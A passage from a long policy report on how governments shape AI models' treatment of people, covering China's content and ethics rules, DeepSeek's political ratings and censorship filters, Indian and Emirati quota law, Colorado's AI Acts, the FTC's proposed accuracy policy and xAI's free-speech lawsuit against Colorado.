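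The regulator also acts against products already on the market. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that the first phase of a campaign against AI abuses dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over six million items of illegal information. Those totals don't show how many cases, if any, involved discrimination. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter demands while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

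### Rules about decisions

China has rules about how algorithms treat people, as opposed to how they talk about them. Rules from 2022 forbid companies to use customers' preferences or buying habits to impose unreasonably different prices or terms, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a lawyers' guide to Chinese AI regulation by 解, 任 and 周 (2026). An early draft would also have banned "discriminatory or biased user tags" in recommendation systems, but Convergence Analysis notes that the final version left this out. Article 24 of the 2021 Personal Information Protection Law goes further by requiring automated decisions to be fair and letting people refuse a decision with major effects on them if a machine made it alone.

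China's closest thing to a rule on weighing people against each other is a set of trial measures on the ethical review of AI, which ten government bodies published in April 2026. The measures apply to AI research and development that may pose ethical risks, including to life and health, so they can cover the hospital model that the 2023 Measures do not. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* has an unofficial translation. Before a project starts, an ethics committee must check whether the developer has taken steps to prevent bias and to ensure "objectivity and inclusiveness" when a system allocates resources, provides opportunities or makes decisions.

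The committee normally belongs to the organisation that wants to run the project. It has 30 days to approve the plan, ask for changes or reject it, and it must generally review the project again within a year. Some projects, such as those with highly automated decisions, also need a review by outside experts organised by the government. Zhu (2026), in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, adds that the measures single out human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, mental states or physical health.

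It's hard to predict what a committee would do with the two patients. A member could object that a weight of 0.5 for non-citizens isn't inclusive, and the developer could reply that the formula is objective because it treats every non-citizen the same. Objectivity doesn't settle which differences between patients should count. The committees also have a political role. *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, CSET's introduction to a translation of the draft, describes their job as confirming that AI doesn't endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party.

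In May 2026 China's cybersecurity standards committee published more general ethics guidelines with nine principles, including "Life Above All Else". SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, translates the official summary in *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026). The principle puts life above other things, much like the German rule that a car should hit property rather than people. The summary doesn't rank one life above another, but it says developers should focus on vulnerable groups, which might justify some preference for them. But SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* notes that the guidelines create no new rules.

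Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, includes the term "value alignment". Wang Yingchun, a researcher quoted in China Daily, explains the framework as a way to keep technology under human control and protect national security, social stability and humanity's survival, though the term could refer to priorities between people. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that a third version followed in September 2026 and extends to AI agents and open-source models. China still has no general AI law, though its planning agency said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on one.

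### Does DeepSeek favour China?

If the rules work as the government intends, Chinese models should describe China more favourably than other models do. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) tested this in March 2025 by asking four models to rate six world leaders and several countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). The models were China's DeepSeek, France's Mistral, and two American ones, OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok. Each model gave between 1,200 and 10,000 responses over three days. The questions about leaders covered their records on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment.

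All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively. Every model except DeepSeek also rated Xi Jinping negatively. But DeepSeek consistently rated Macron above Xi, and rated Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Among the countries and territories, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. DeepSeek therefore favoured China only relative to the other models, which rated China and Russia even lower.

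The other models showed little sign of bias towards their home countries. Mistral didn't rate Macron more favourably than foreign models did, and the American models rated the American president poorly. Grok rated Zelenskyy highly although Elon Musk, who owns xAI, was criticising him at the time.

The large samples make these results look more certain than they are. A thousand answers to the same question come from one model rather than a thousand people, so even a small difference between two models will count as statistically significant. The models tested are also old by now. More importantly, a model's opinion of Xi Jinping doesn't show how much it values a Chinese patient's life. The exchange-rate tests described earlier come closer to measuring that, and DeepSeek's unusual result there was a preference for native-born Americans over immigrants.

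Chang and colleagues also tested whether a good opinion of a leader makes a model more likely to accept false claims about them. They assigned DeepSeek and GPT-4o an opinion of each leader, then asked how far the models agreed with false claims that were either flattering (that Putin rides bears) or hostile (that Xi was under house arrest during a coup). The better the assigned opinion, the more both models agreed with the flattering claims. The assigned opinion had less effect on GPT-4o's agreement with hostile claims, and it barely changed DeepSeek's answers to those about Xi and Macron. Since the researchers supplied the opinions, the experiment mainly shows that a model can answer consistently with an opinion it is given. It doesn't establish that DeepSeek's own mild sympathy for Xi leads it to accept propaganda.

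### Data, training and filters

A model can come to favour a government because of the text it learned from, because its developer trained it to, or because separate software blocks some of its answers. China's standard covers all three. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, developers must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy", they must leave out the whole source. A foreign newspaper in which 6% of the sampled articles broke the rules on political content would be left out entirely, including its articles on football and medicine.

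During training, developers must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality. They must also have a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight political risks but only 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination.

The audit's language comparison is good evidence that training data influences what models value. DeepSeek rated Xi and China more favourably in Chinese than in English, and GPT-4o showed a broadly similar pattern. OpenAI doesn't have to follow the Chinese standard, so the most likely explanation is that Chinese text online is more favourable to China's government, partly because censors have removed criticism. If so, Beijing influences American models without giving their developers orders.

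Data probably doesn't explain everything. When Chang and colleagues asked DeepSeek about Xi, its written reasoning included a reminder to avoid commenting on domestic policies, and its final answer declared resolute support for his leadership. The researchers take this as evidence of a deliberate restriction, which is plausible, but the reasoning doesn't show whether an engineer wrote such an instruction or the model learned the habit from examples.

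Filters are easier to identify because DeepSeek publishes its models, so anyone can run them without the company's app. In early 2025, users saw the app begin an answer on a sensitive subject and then delete it. When journalists ran the model outside the app, the deletions stopped, which showed that they came from a filter. But the model itself still gave many answers that were evasive or followed the government's line. Since removing the filter was not enough, the American company Perplexity then retrained the model to answer such questions.

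In a study published in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared Chinese and Western models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused far more often, and the gap between Chinese and Western models was larger than the gap between questions in Chinese and in English. This suggests that developers' choices affect refusals more than the language of the question does. But the study is about censorship, and doesn't test whether Chinese models would treat Chinese people better than others.

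### India and the United Arab Emirates

India has relied mostly on guidance. In March 2024 its technology ministry advised online platforms that their AI models must not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten election integrity. The first version also told companies to get government permission before releasing unreliable or under-tested models, but the ministry dropped that demand two weeks later. The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 make fairness and equity one of seven principles and advise against a separate AI law for now.

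India's constitution sets firmer rules. Article 15 forbids the state to discriminate against citizens only because of religion, race, caste, sex or place of birth, but other clauses permit quotas, such as the one for government jobs mentioned earlier. A government system that sorts job applications therefore has to ignore caste except when applying the quota.

Eligibility for the quota also depends on religion. Under a presidential order of 1950, as later amended, only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists can belong to the Scheduled Castes, the official name for the castes that this quota covers. If a man from one of these castes becomes a Christian, he loses his claim to a reserved job, even if his neighbours treat him as before. An AI system that applies the quota must therefore check religion as well as caste. This priority rule is based on legal status and comes from quota law, so an engineer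 who read only the AI guidelines would miss it.

India also shows why a developer's standard list of protected groups may not be enough. A company that tests its model only for race and sex bias won't detect caste bias. In 2023, Khyati Khandelwal and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 usually preferred sentences that fitted stereotypes about caste and religion in India to sentences that reversed them.

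In the United Arab Emirates, the state helps build the models. Abu Dhabi's government funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models. A public university in Abu Dhabi worked with G42, a company with close ties to the state, on an Arabic model called Jais. A government that sponsors a model can influence its values through funding and the choice of data, without passing a law. Arabic made up nearly 30% of the first Jais model's training text, a far higher share than in most Western models.

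The Emirates' AI charter of 2024 has twelve principles, including one on algorithmic bias, but as in India, an important priority between people comes from other rules, here those on employment. The labour law forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex, religion, national origin and other traits, but it doesn't count measures to bring more Emirati citizens into the workforce as discrimination. Private companies with 50 or more employees have had to raise the share of citizens in skilled jobs by two percentage points a year, to reach 10% by the end of 2026. Since about nine in ten residents are foreigners, a hiring model that gave nationality no weight could easily leave an employer below the quota and facing a fine.

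### Protecting minorities or silencing them

The best argument for this kind of direction is that somebody's values will shape a model anyway. If India's government does nothing, a few engineers in California will decide whether a chatbot treats caste as a serious matter. A government that most people in the country accept has a better claim to decide that than a foreign company. The earlier finding that chatbots' advice is more individualist than the values of people in countries such as Nigeria gives this view some support.

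State rules for models may also benefit minorities. Rumours on messaging apps have led to mob killings in India, and a model that produced convincing lies about Muslims or Dalits on request could make such violence more likely. China's ban on promoting ethnic hatred could prevent similar harm if officials applied it evenly.

But the same officials decide what counts as hatred and what counts as disunity. Suppose a Uyghur student asks a Chinese chatbot whether the police treat Uyghurs unfairly. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. A chatbot that repeated this would risk breaking the ban on content that harms the nation's image, so changing the subject would be safer for its developer. The first half of Article 4 thus undermines the second, because discrimination is harder to correct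 when people aren't allowed to describe it.

The duty to prevent discrimination doesn't cover the most dangerous systems either. In 2019 Human Rights Watch examined an app that police in Xinjiang used to decide whom to investigate, and found that it flagged people for lawful behaviour such as using a lot of electricity or avoiding their own front door. The duty would not have restrained the app, because it applies only to generative AI services that are open to the public.

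Every country restricts some speech, as a defender of China's rules could point out. Germany, for example, punishes Holocaust denial. The Chinese standard also does require models to answer ordinary questions about ethnic groups and politics. But a German who thinks a restriction goes too far can say so in a newspaper and challenge it before a court that has struck down the government's own laws, while in China both the courts and the newspapers answer to the Communist Party.

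Democracies can blur the same line. India's March 2024 advisory was about bias and discrimination, but it was prompted by a complaint about how Google's chatbot answered when asked whether the prime minister was a fascist.

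## Why do Colorado and the US federal government disagree about AI discrimination?

In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems. The Trump administration sees such laws as forcing companies to make models less truthful, and has used federal purchasing and consumer protection law to oppose them. Colorado has since replaced its law with a much weaker one, but the two sides still disagree about whether adjusting a model that treats groups unequally removes an error, as Colorado's legislators thought, or often adds one, as federal officials think.

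### Colorado's 2024 Act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected trait, so it covered disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. It listed some traits that the main federal statutes leave out, such as limited proficiency in English and veteran status, and also covered any other trait that state or federal law protects. It didn't mention wealth, homelessness or immigration status.

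The Act required companies to look in advance for unequal results that were already illegal, whereas ordinary anti-discrimination law is mostly enforced only after someone complains. The word "unlawful" limited the Act to those results, so it didn't make new kinds of unequal results illegal.

Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination. The duty applied to systems that made, or were a substantial factor in, decisions about education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, healthcare, legal services and essential government services. A developer had to give its customers a summary of the training data, the system's known limits and how it had tested the system for bias. A deployer had to run a risk management programme, assess each system at least once a year, and report any discrimination it found to the attorney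 general within 90 days. If a company did all this, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip most of the paperwork if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data, but they still owed the duty of care.

Opponents of the Act thought one exception made it lopsided. A company could use an AI system to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" without this counting as algorithmic discrimination. An employer could therefore have used AI to show its job adverts to more women. On a natural reading, it could not have relied on the exception to prefer women among the applicants, because choosing from a pool doesn't expand it. But the Act didn't define "participant", so a college or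 training scheme might have tried to apply the exception more broadly. Federal civil rights law would still have applied to anyone who did.

None of this was ever tested. The legislature delayed the Act's start date from February to 30 June 2026, and xAI sued to stop the Act. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* adds that the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised not to enforce the Act that summer while a replacement was pending.

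### What replaced it

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) lists what the legislature dropped, including the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments. The remaining rules are mostly about telling people that a machine was involved.

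| | 2024 Act (never took effect) | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes, for developers and deployers | No |
| Yearly impact assessment | Yes, for most deployers | No |
| What developers tell deployers | Includes how they tested for bias | Intended uses, kinds of training data, known limits |
| Explanation after a bad outcome | Main reasons for the decision | The decision and the system's role in it, within 30 days |
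| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores or predictions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Suppose a Denver employer rejects a woman after a screening tool gives her a low score. Under the new Act, the employer must tell her what part the tool played. She can then ask what kinds of data it used, correct a wrong employment date, and request a review by a trained person who doesn't simply default to the tool's output. But she can't demand a correction of the score itself, and the Act doesn't require anyone to check whether the tool tends to give women low scores. Someone would have to compare many applicants to find a pattern like the one in Amazon's old tool, and she will see only her own file.

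She can still sue under Colorado's older anti-discrimination law, and the new Act helps her do so. It confirms that a developer may be liable as well as the employer, in proportion to its fault, if the employer used the tool as the developer intended. It also voids contracts in which one company agrees to cover the damages for the other's discrimination. To keep Workday in his federal case, Derek Mobley had to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent. A plaintiff in Colorado can instead cite a statute that names developers.

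The Act largely exempts hospitals and others covered by federal health privacy law, except when they hire staff. In the two-patient example, patient A would get little more than a general notice that the hospital uses advanced technology.

### Rules still in draft

Only the attorney general can enforce the new Act's requirements. If a violation can be fixed, he must generally give the company 60 days to fix it before suing, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the extra work in the first fiscal year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one additional employee.

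The attorney general must also write detailed rules before the Act starts. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists a first draft on 11 August 2026, a revised draft on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter written for the hearing on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) expected the final rules only shortly before the start date. The attorney general had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but Crenshaw objected that the promise was not binding and asked for a grace period of at least twelve months.

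The most important argument about the draft is over when a system's output "materially influences" a decision, because the Act applies only if it does. Under the October draft, the attorney general would presume this influence whenever the person deciding looked at an output about the applicant and then reached a result consistent with it. Crenshaw thinks this confuses correlation with causation, because the rule would cover a recruiter who independently agreed with an accurate tool. That's a reasonable complaint, but without some presumption an employer could nearly always claim that the recruiter had decided alone, and no applicant could prove otherwise. The draft also lets employers rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information.

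Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, pressed for stronger rules at the same hearing. When the governor signed the Act, xAI's lawsuit was a possible cause of delay, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the Act to start on 1 January (*A view from DC*, 2026).

### What federal agencies may buy

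On the federal side, Executive Order 14319 came first, in July 2025. It sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. Ideological neutrality forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as the main ideology to keep out. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and other historical figures when users asked for pictures of them.

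In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, told agencies how to apply the principles. Agencies must write them into new contracts for language models, and into existing contracts where feasible. A seller must supply at least an acceptable-use policy, documents that summarise how the model works and was tested, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, such as the model's standing instructions or the results of bias tests. Under the order, a seller that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time must pay to have its model removed.

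These terms mostly make developers disclose how they have shaped a model, which is easier to check than whether the model's answers are neutral. But they don't affect a conventional scoring tool that a Denver employer buys, or a state law about that tool.

### From "woke AI" to state law

In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, President Trump named Colorado's 2024 Act as a state law that would make companies embed "ideological bias" in their models. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* objects that the Act didn't expressly require this, only measures against algorithmic discrimination. The disagreement depends on whether those measures distort a model. Trump assumed in the order that they do, without showing it.

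A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Preempting one requires a federal statute or a rule that an agency issues under authority from Congress. Congress had been unwilling to help, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed freeze on state AI laws.

The administration therefore looked for an existing statute. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A state law that forced companies to deceive their customers would arguably conflict with that ban. The order gave the FTC 90 days to explain how Section 5 applies to AI and when it overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs", but the agency took more than six months.

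### The FTC's argument

The result was the FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released on 1 July. Both voting commissioners approved its publication.

The FTC's argument begins with what users expect. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC quotes AI companies' marketing to show that they have presented their products as giving the best and most reliable answer that technology and cost allow. This is a sensible place to start, since companies should keep their promises. But many of them also advertise their models as safe and fair, and a reasonable user may expect that too.

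The FTC then applies its usual test for deception, which Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026) summarises as a material claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A company probably fails this test if it steers a model away from the objectives that users set or reasonably expect and "toward unexpected objectives", a phrase that Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes from the proposal. For example, a manager might ask a chatbot to name the best qualified of five applicants. If its developer had secretly trained it to favour certain groups, the manager would not get what she asked for.

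Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that mistakes caused by real technical limits don't break the law by themselves, and that companies may block illegal content and prevent cyberattacks. But a company could still deceive people by exaggerating its system's accuracy.

A company is not excused because a state required the steering. The FTC reasons in *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), as reproduced by Compliance Alliance, that a company's motive doesn't change whether a customer was misled. This follows from the test, which looks at the effect on the consumer.

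A company may be able to avoid deception by disclosing what its model is designed to prioritise. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* says this would require a prominent and persistent notice that the system puts, for example, compliance with state law ahead of the accuracy that consumers expect. Few companies would want to display such a notice. A developer that had stopped its tool from penalising women's colleges would also be conceding that the tool had become less accurate, which it doesn't believe.

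Finally, the FTC (2026) said in its announcement that Colorado's law appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output for ideological ends, and that such a law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a ...". A state law is impliedly preempted when it is incompatible with federal law, even though Congress didn't expressly override it.

### Two weaknesses in the theory

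The FTC's remedy weakens its case for preemption. Courts find a conflict most readily when nobody can obey both laws. If a company can satisfy the FTC with a notice and then follow Colorado's law, it can obey both. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group generally sceptical of regulation, told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to also comply with the FTC Act.

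A court can also find a conflict if a state law frustrates the purpose of a federal one. The center also doubts that state AI laws do this, because they don't necessarily get in the way of preventing deception. States have long protected consumers, and courts have not treated the FTC Act as leaving them no room to do so.

The other weakness is that the FTC targeted a law that Colorado had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* less than two weeks after the proposal appeared. The 2026 Act has no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so it is hard to see which of its requirements would make a company alter a model's output. The remaining pressure to do so comes from anti-discrimination law, some of which is federal. Workers can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII, so an employer might ask for the same correction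 to comply with that statute. The preemption theory doesn't apply in that case, because one federal statute doesn't preempt another.

The proposal was open for comments until 31 July. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. Even a final statement would only announce how the FTC intends to use its powers. It would not bind courts, which would decide whether a state law conflicts with Section 5, but a company worried about an investigation might change its behaviour long before any court ruled.

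### Who objected, and why

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organisations ask the FTC to withdraw the proposal in their letter *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026). The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* responds most directly to the substance of the proposal. It accuses the FTC of claiming that any attempt to deal with bias makes a system less accurate, and argues that more than a decade of research contradicts this.

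Others worry more about the power that the FTC would gain. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that the government is not allowed to make itself the arbiter of truth. If no alignment is free of ideology, as *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* argues, the FTC could in practice accuse almost any developer of steering and would have to choose which ones to pursue.

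Critics who distrust regulation in general make a similar complaint. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) notes that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer. It compares the proposal to the FTC's 1978 attempt to restrict television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress cut the agency's powers. Conservatives have long criticised that kind of intervention, so it is odd that a Republican administration is attempting something like it.

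The FTC's general idea also has supporters. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, argues that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as people rely on them for medical, legal and financial help. Few of the critics would want a company to be free to slant such advice in secret, but they mostly deny that reducing discrimination is an example of that.

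### Accurate about what?

A hiring model shows why the two sides are arguing about different things. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 past applicants, 500 men and 500 women, and half of each group could have done the job well. The managers hired 80% of the capable men and 20% of the other men. They hired women at half those rates, taking 40% of the capable women and 10% of the others.

A developer could train a model to copy these decisions, and it might do so perfectly. The developer could instead correct the model to judge women by the standard the managers used for men. The corrected model picks the same men as before and twice as many women, including all the women the managers hired.

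| Model | Matches the managers' decisions | Right about who could do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the managers | 100% | 72.5% |
| Judges women as the managers judged men | 87.5% | 80% |

(The last column counts a model as right when it picks a capable applicant or rejects one who isn't.)

The correction made the model 12.5 percentage points less accurate at predicting past decisions but 7.5 points more accurate at predicting job performance. Employers buy these tools to find good workers, so the second meaning of "accurate" is closer to what they expect. By the FTC's own reasoning, a developer that sells the uncorrected model as a way to find the best candidates has more to explain than one that sells the corrected model. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by the law firm ZwillGen, likewise argues that the proposal misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what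 "accurate" means for them.

In practice, nobody can look up the last column. The company knows how the people it hired performed, but not how the people it rejected would have. The managers who undervalued women may also have written the performance reviews. Somebody has to choose a stand-in for good work, and a bad choice, like Optum's use of costs, can build the old bias into a measure that looks objective.

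The federal government's worry makes more sense in a different case. Suppose 250 of the 500 men can do the job but only 200 of the 500 women, because fewer women have had the right training. The company has 450 vacancies, and a perfect model would fill them with the 450 capable people. But the developer fears a complaint about disparate impact and makes the model pick 225 men and 225 women, so 25 capable men lose their places to 25 women who can't do the job. This correction does make the model less accurate at predicting performance, and an employer who didn't know about it would have good reason to feel cheated.

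Colorado's 2024 Act probably didn't require that. It covered only unlawful impact, and an employer can usually defend a test that predicts job performance. But its vague duty of care might have pushed cautious companies toward it anyway, because equal numbers are easier to show a regulator than a valid prediction. A better policy would distinguish the two corrections by requiring companies to state what the model is supposed to predict and whether the change improves that prediction. Neither Colorado's new Act nor the FTC's theory requires this.

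The two governments also want to protect different people. The FTC's theory protects the user, here the employer, while Colorado's laws protect the applicant, who never chose the tool and may not know it exists. A notice can end the deception without helping the applicant. In the two-patient example, a developer that secretly gave non-citizens a weight of 0.5 would deceive a hospital that expected purely medical scores. If the hospital had asked for that weight, it would not have been deceived, but patient A would still lose the treatment.

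Congress could settle which government's rules prevail by expressly overriding state laws. The news outlet Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the three main proposals on advanced AI before Congress in early December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. They would set up federal evaluations of the most powerful models and let the government block dangerous ones, but none would override stronger state laws.

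## Do free speech and equal protection limit what a US government may order?

Congress can override a state law, but neither Congress nor a state can override the Constitution. The First Amendment stops governments from restricting speech or forcing people to speak. The Fourteenth requires states to give everyone the equal protection of the laws, and courts hold the federal government to nearly the same standard. (The US Constitution has no explicit guarantee of human dignity like the one that limits German lawmakers.)

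No court has yet decided how these limits apply to an AI model's priorities. The closest case is a lawsuit that xAI, maker of the Grok models, filed against Colorado in April 2026.

### The suit against Colorado

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) has six counts. Two are about free speech, because Colorado's 2024 Act would have made developers guard against discrimination by their models and publish how they did it. Two are about interstate commerce. The company has no office in Colorado, but it might have been liable if a clinic in another state had used Grok in treating a visitor from Denver. The remaining counts are that the Act was too vague and that it violated equal protection. Each violation could have cost $20,000.

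The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 it may join any equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public, so the judge had to let it in. Its main argument, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, is that companies afraid of liability would adjust their systems until group differences disappeared, and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". In the Justice Department's announcement, the head of its civil rights division said such laws made companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that joining the case was the administration's first move in court against state AI regulation.

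Three days later, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung suspended enforcement. All sides had asked him to, because Colorado's legislators were likely to rewrite the law. His order also covers any replacement they passed in the same session, including the 2026 Act. Once Colorado adopts its final rules, xAI has 28 days to ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block the law while the case continues. The attorney general can't investigate or punish any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

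For example, if Colorado adopted its rules on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January to file. The Act would already have taken effect on 1 January, but the attorney general would have to ignore violations for weeks or months.

By mid-November xAI hadn't filed its request, Colorado hadn't filed a brief defending the law, and no judge had ruled on any of the six counts. Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold* reports that Griswold won the November election for attorney general. She will inherit the case from Phil Weiser, because xAI sued him in his official capacity.

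The company will probably have to rewrite much of its complaint, since the duty of care it attacks no longer exists. But any state that imposes a similar duty can expect the same arguments.

### Whose speech is a model's output?

xAI begins with the choices that go into a model. Developers decide which texts to train it on, which answers to reward and what standing instructions to give it. In one of the company's examples, a developer from Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets trains a model to name Shai Gilgeous-Alexander as the best basketball player, instead of Denver's Nikola Jokić. Grok's own instructions tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that are well supported. xAI concludes that such choices express a developer's values.

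The main precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media platforms remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and ranks other people's posts. If so, training a model to answer in a particular way is probably expression too.

The comparison is weaker for priorities that nobody chose. The majority in *Moody* left open the case of a feed that only gives users what their behaviour suggests they want. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also wondered whether a platform that leaves its decisions to an AI tool is still making an expressive choice. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted GPT-4o to favour Nigerians over Americans, so it's hard to see whose opinion that ranking expresses. Some of xAI's own evidence has the same problem. When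 a blogger asked whether to walk or drive to a petrol station 100 feet away to fill up a car, several chatbots answered "Walk". xAI presents this as a sign of "eco-bias", but the chatbots more likely made a mistake.

xAI's next argument avoids this difficulty by relying on users. A model has no constitutional rights, but people have a right to receive speech, whoever produced it. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which Americans had to ask the post office in writing to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The foreign authors had no First Amendment rights, but the American readers did. If the same is true of Grok's answers, it doesn't matter whether anyone at xAI chose the words.

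The company then argues that Colorado regulated speech because of its content. The 2024 Act applied to outputs about jobs, loans and housing, but not protein folding. It also exempted some efforts to increase diversity, which xAI considers favouritism towards one viewpoint. When a law restricts speech in this way, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove that the law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. Governments seldom pass that test, and xAI argues that Colorado couldn't, because other laws already prohibit discrimination.

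### The case for calling it conduct

Colorado could reply that its Act regulated decisions about people, even if those decisions involve words. In 2006, the Supreme Court gave the example of a law against racial discrimination in hiring, which will force an employer to take down a sign that reads "White Applicants Only" but is still a law about hiring.

This reply applies well to conventional scoring tools. If a program gives a résumé 62 out of 100, the employer uses the number to decide whom to interview, and hardly anyone would call it an opinion addressed to the public. In 1985 the Supreme Court gave reduced protection even to a credit report, which contained statements about a business, because it was of interest only to a few subscribers. A state can therefore probably require the developer of a scoring tool to prevent illegal discrimination.

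A general chatbot is harder to classify because the same model may score résumés and write essays about affirmative action. One way to reduce bias, which xAI takes from the research literature, is to add sentences like "she worked as an engineer" to training data that already contains "he worked as an engineer". This could change the essays as well as the scores. A law is legally safer if it applies to the hiring product and lets the developer decide what the model says elsewhere.

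xAI goes much further and argues that every choice it makes in developing Grok is an expressive act. By that reasoning, a bank could claim a constitutional right to whatever bias is in its loan-scoring model.

xAI is also inconsistent about existing law. In its free speech argument, it recommends the older statutes as a less restrictive alternative because they target intentional discrimination. In its commerce argument, it says federal statutes "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes" in the same fields. Title VII does prohibit such outcomes in employment, so it puts much the same pressure on developers as the Colorado law did. A court that accepted xAI's whole argument would have to explain why Title VII is still valid.

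### What courts have ruled so far

Few courts have ruled on AI output, and none has settled whether a developer has a right to choose its model's values. In May 2025, a Florida judge, Anne Conway, let a mother sue Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The judge wasn't prepared to treat the chatbot's words as speech at that early stage, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive them.

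In August 2025 a federal judge in California struck down a state law against deceptive election content, including videos made with AI. That case was easier because people had used AI to make their own political points.

xAI lost the first round of another case in September 2026, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains. Minnesota had banned AI tools that make fake nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued five days before the ban took effect, and the judge refused a preliminary injunction mainly because the company had waited almost three months. The judge did not discuss whether the ban violates free speech, and xAI has appealed.

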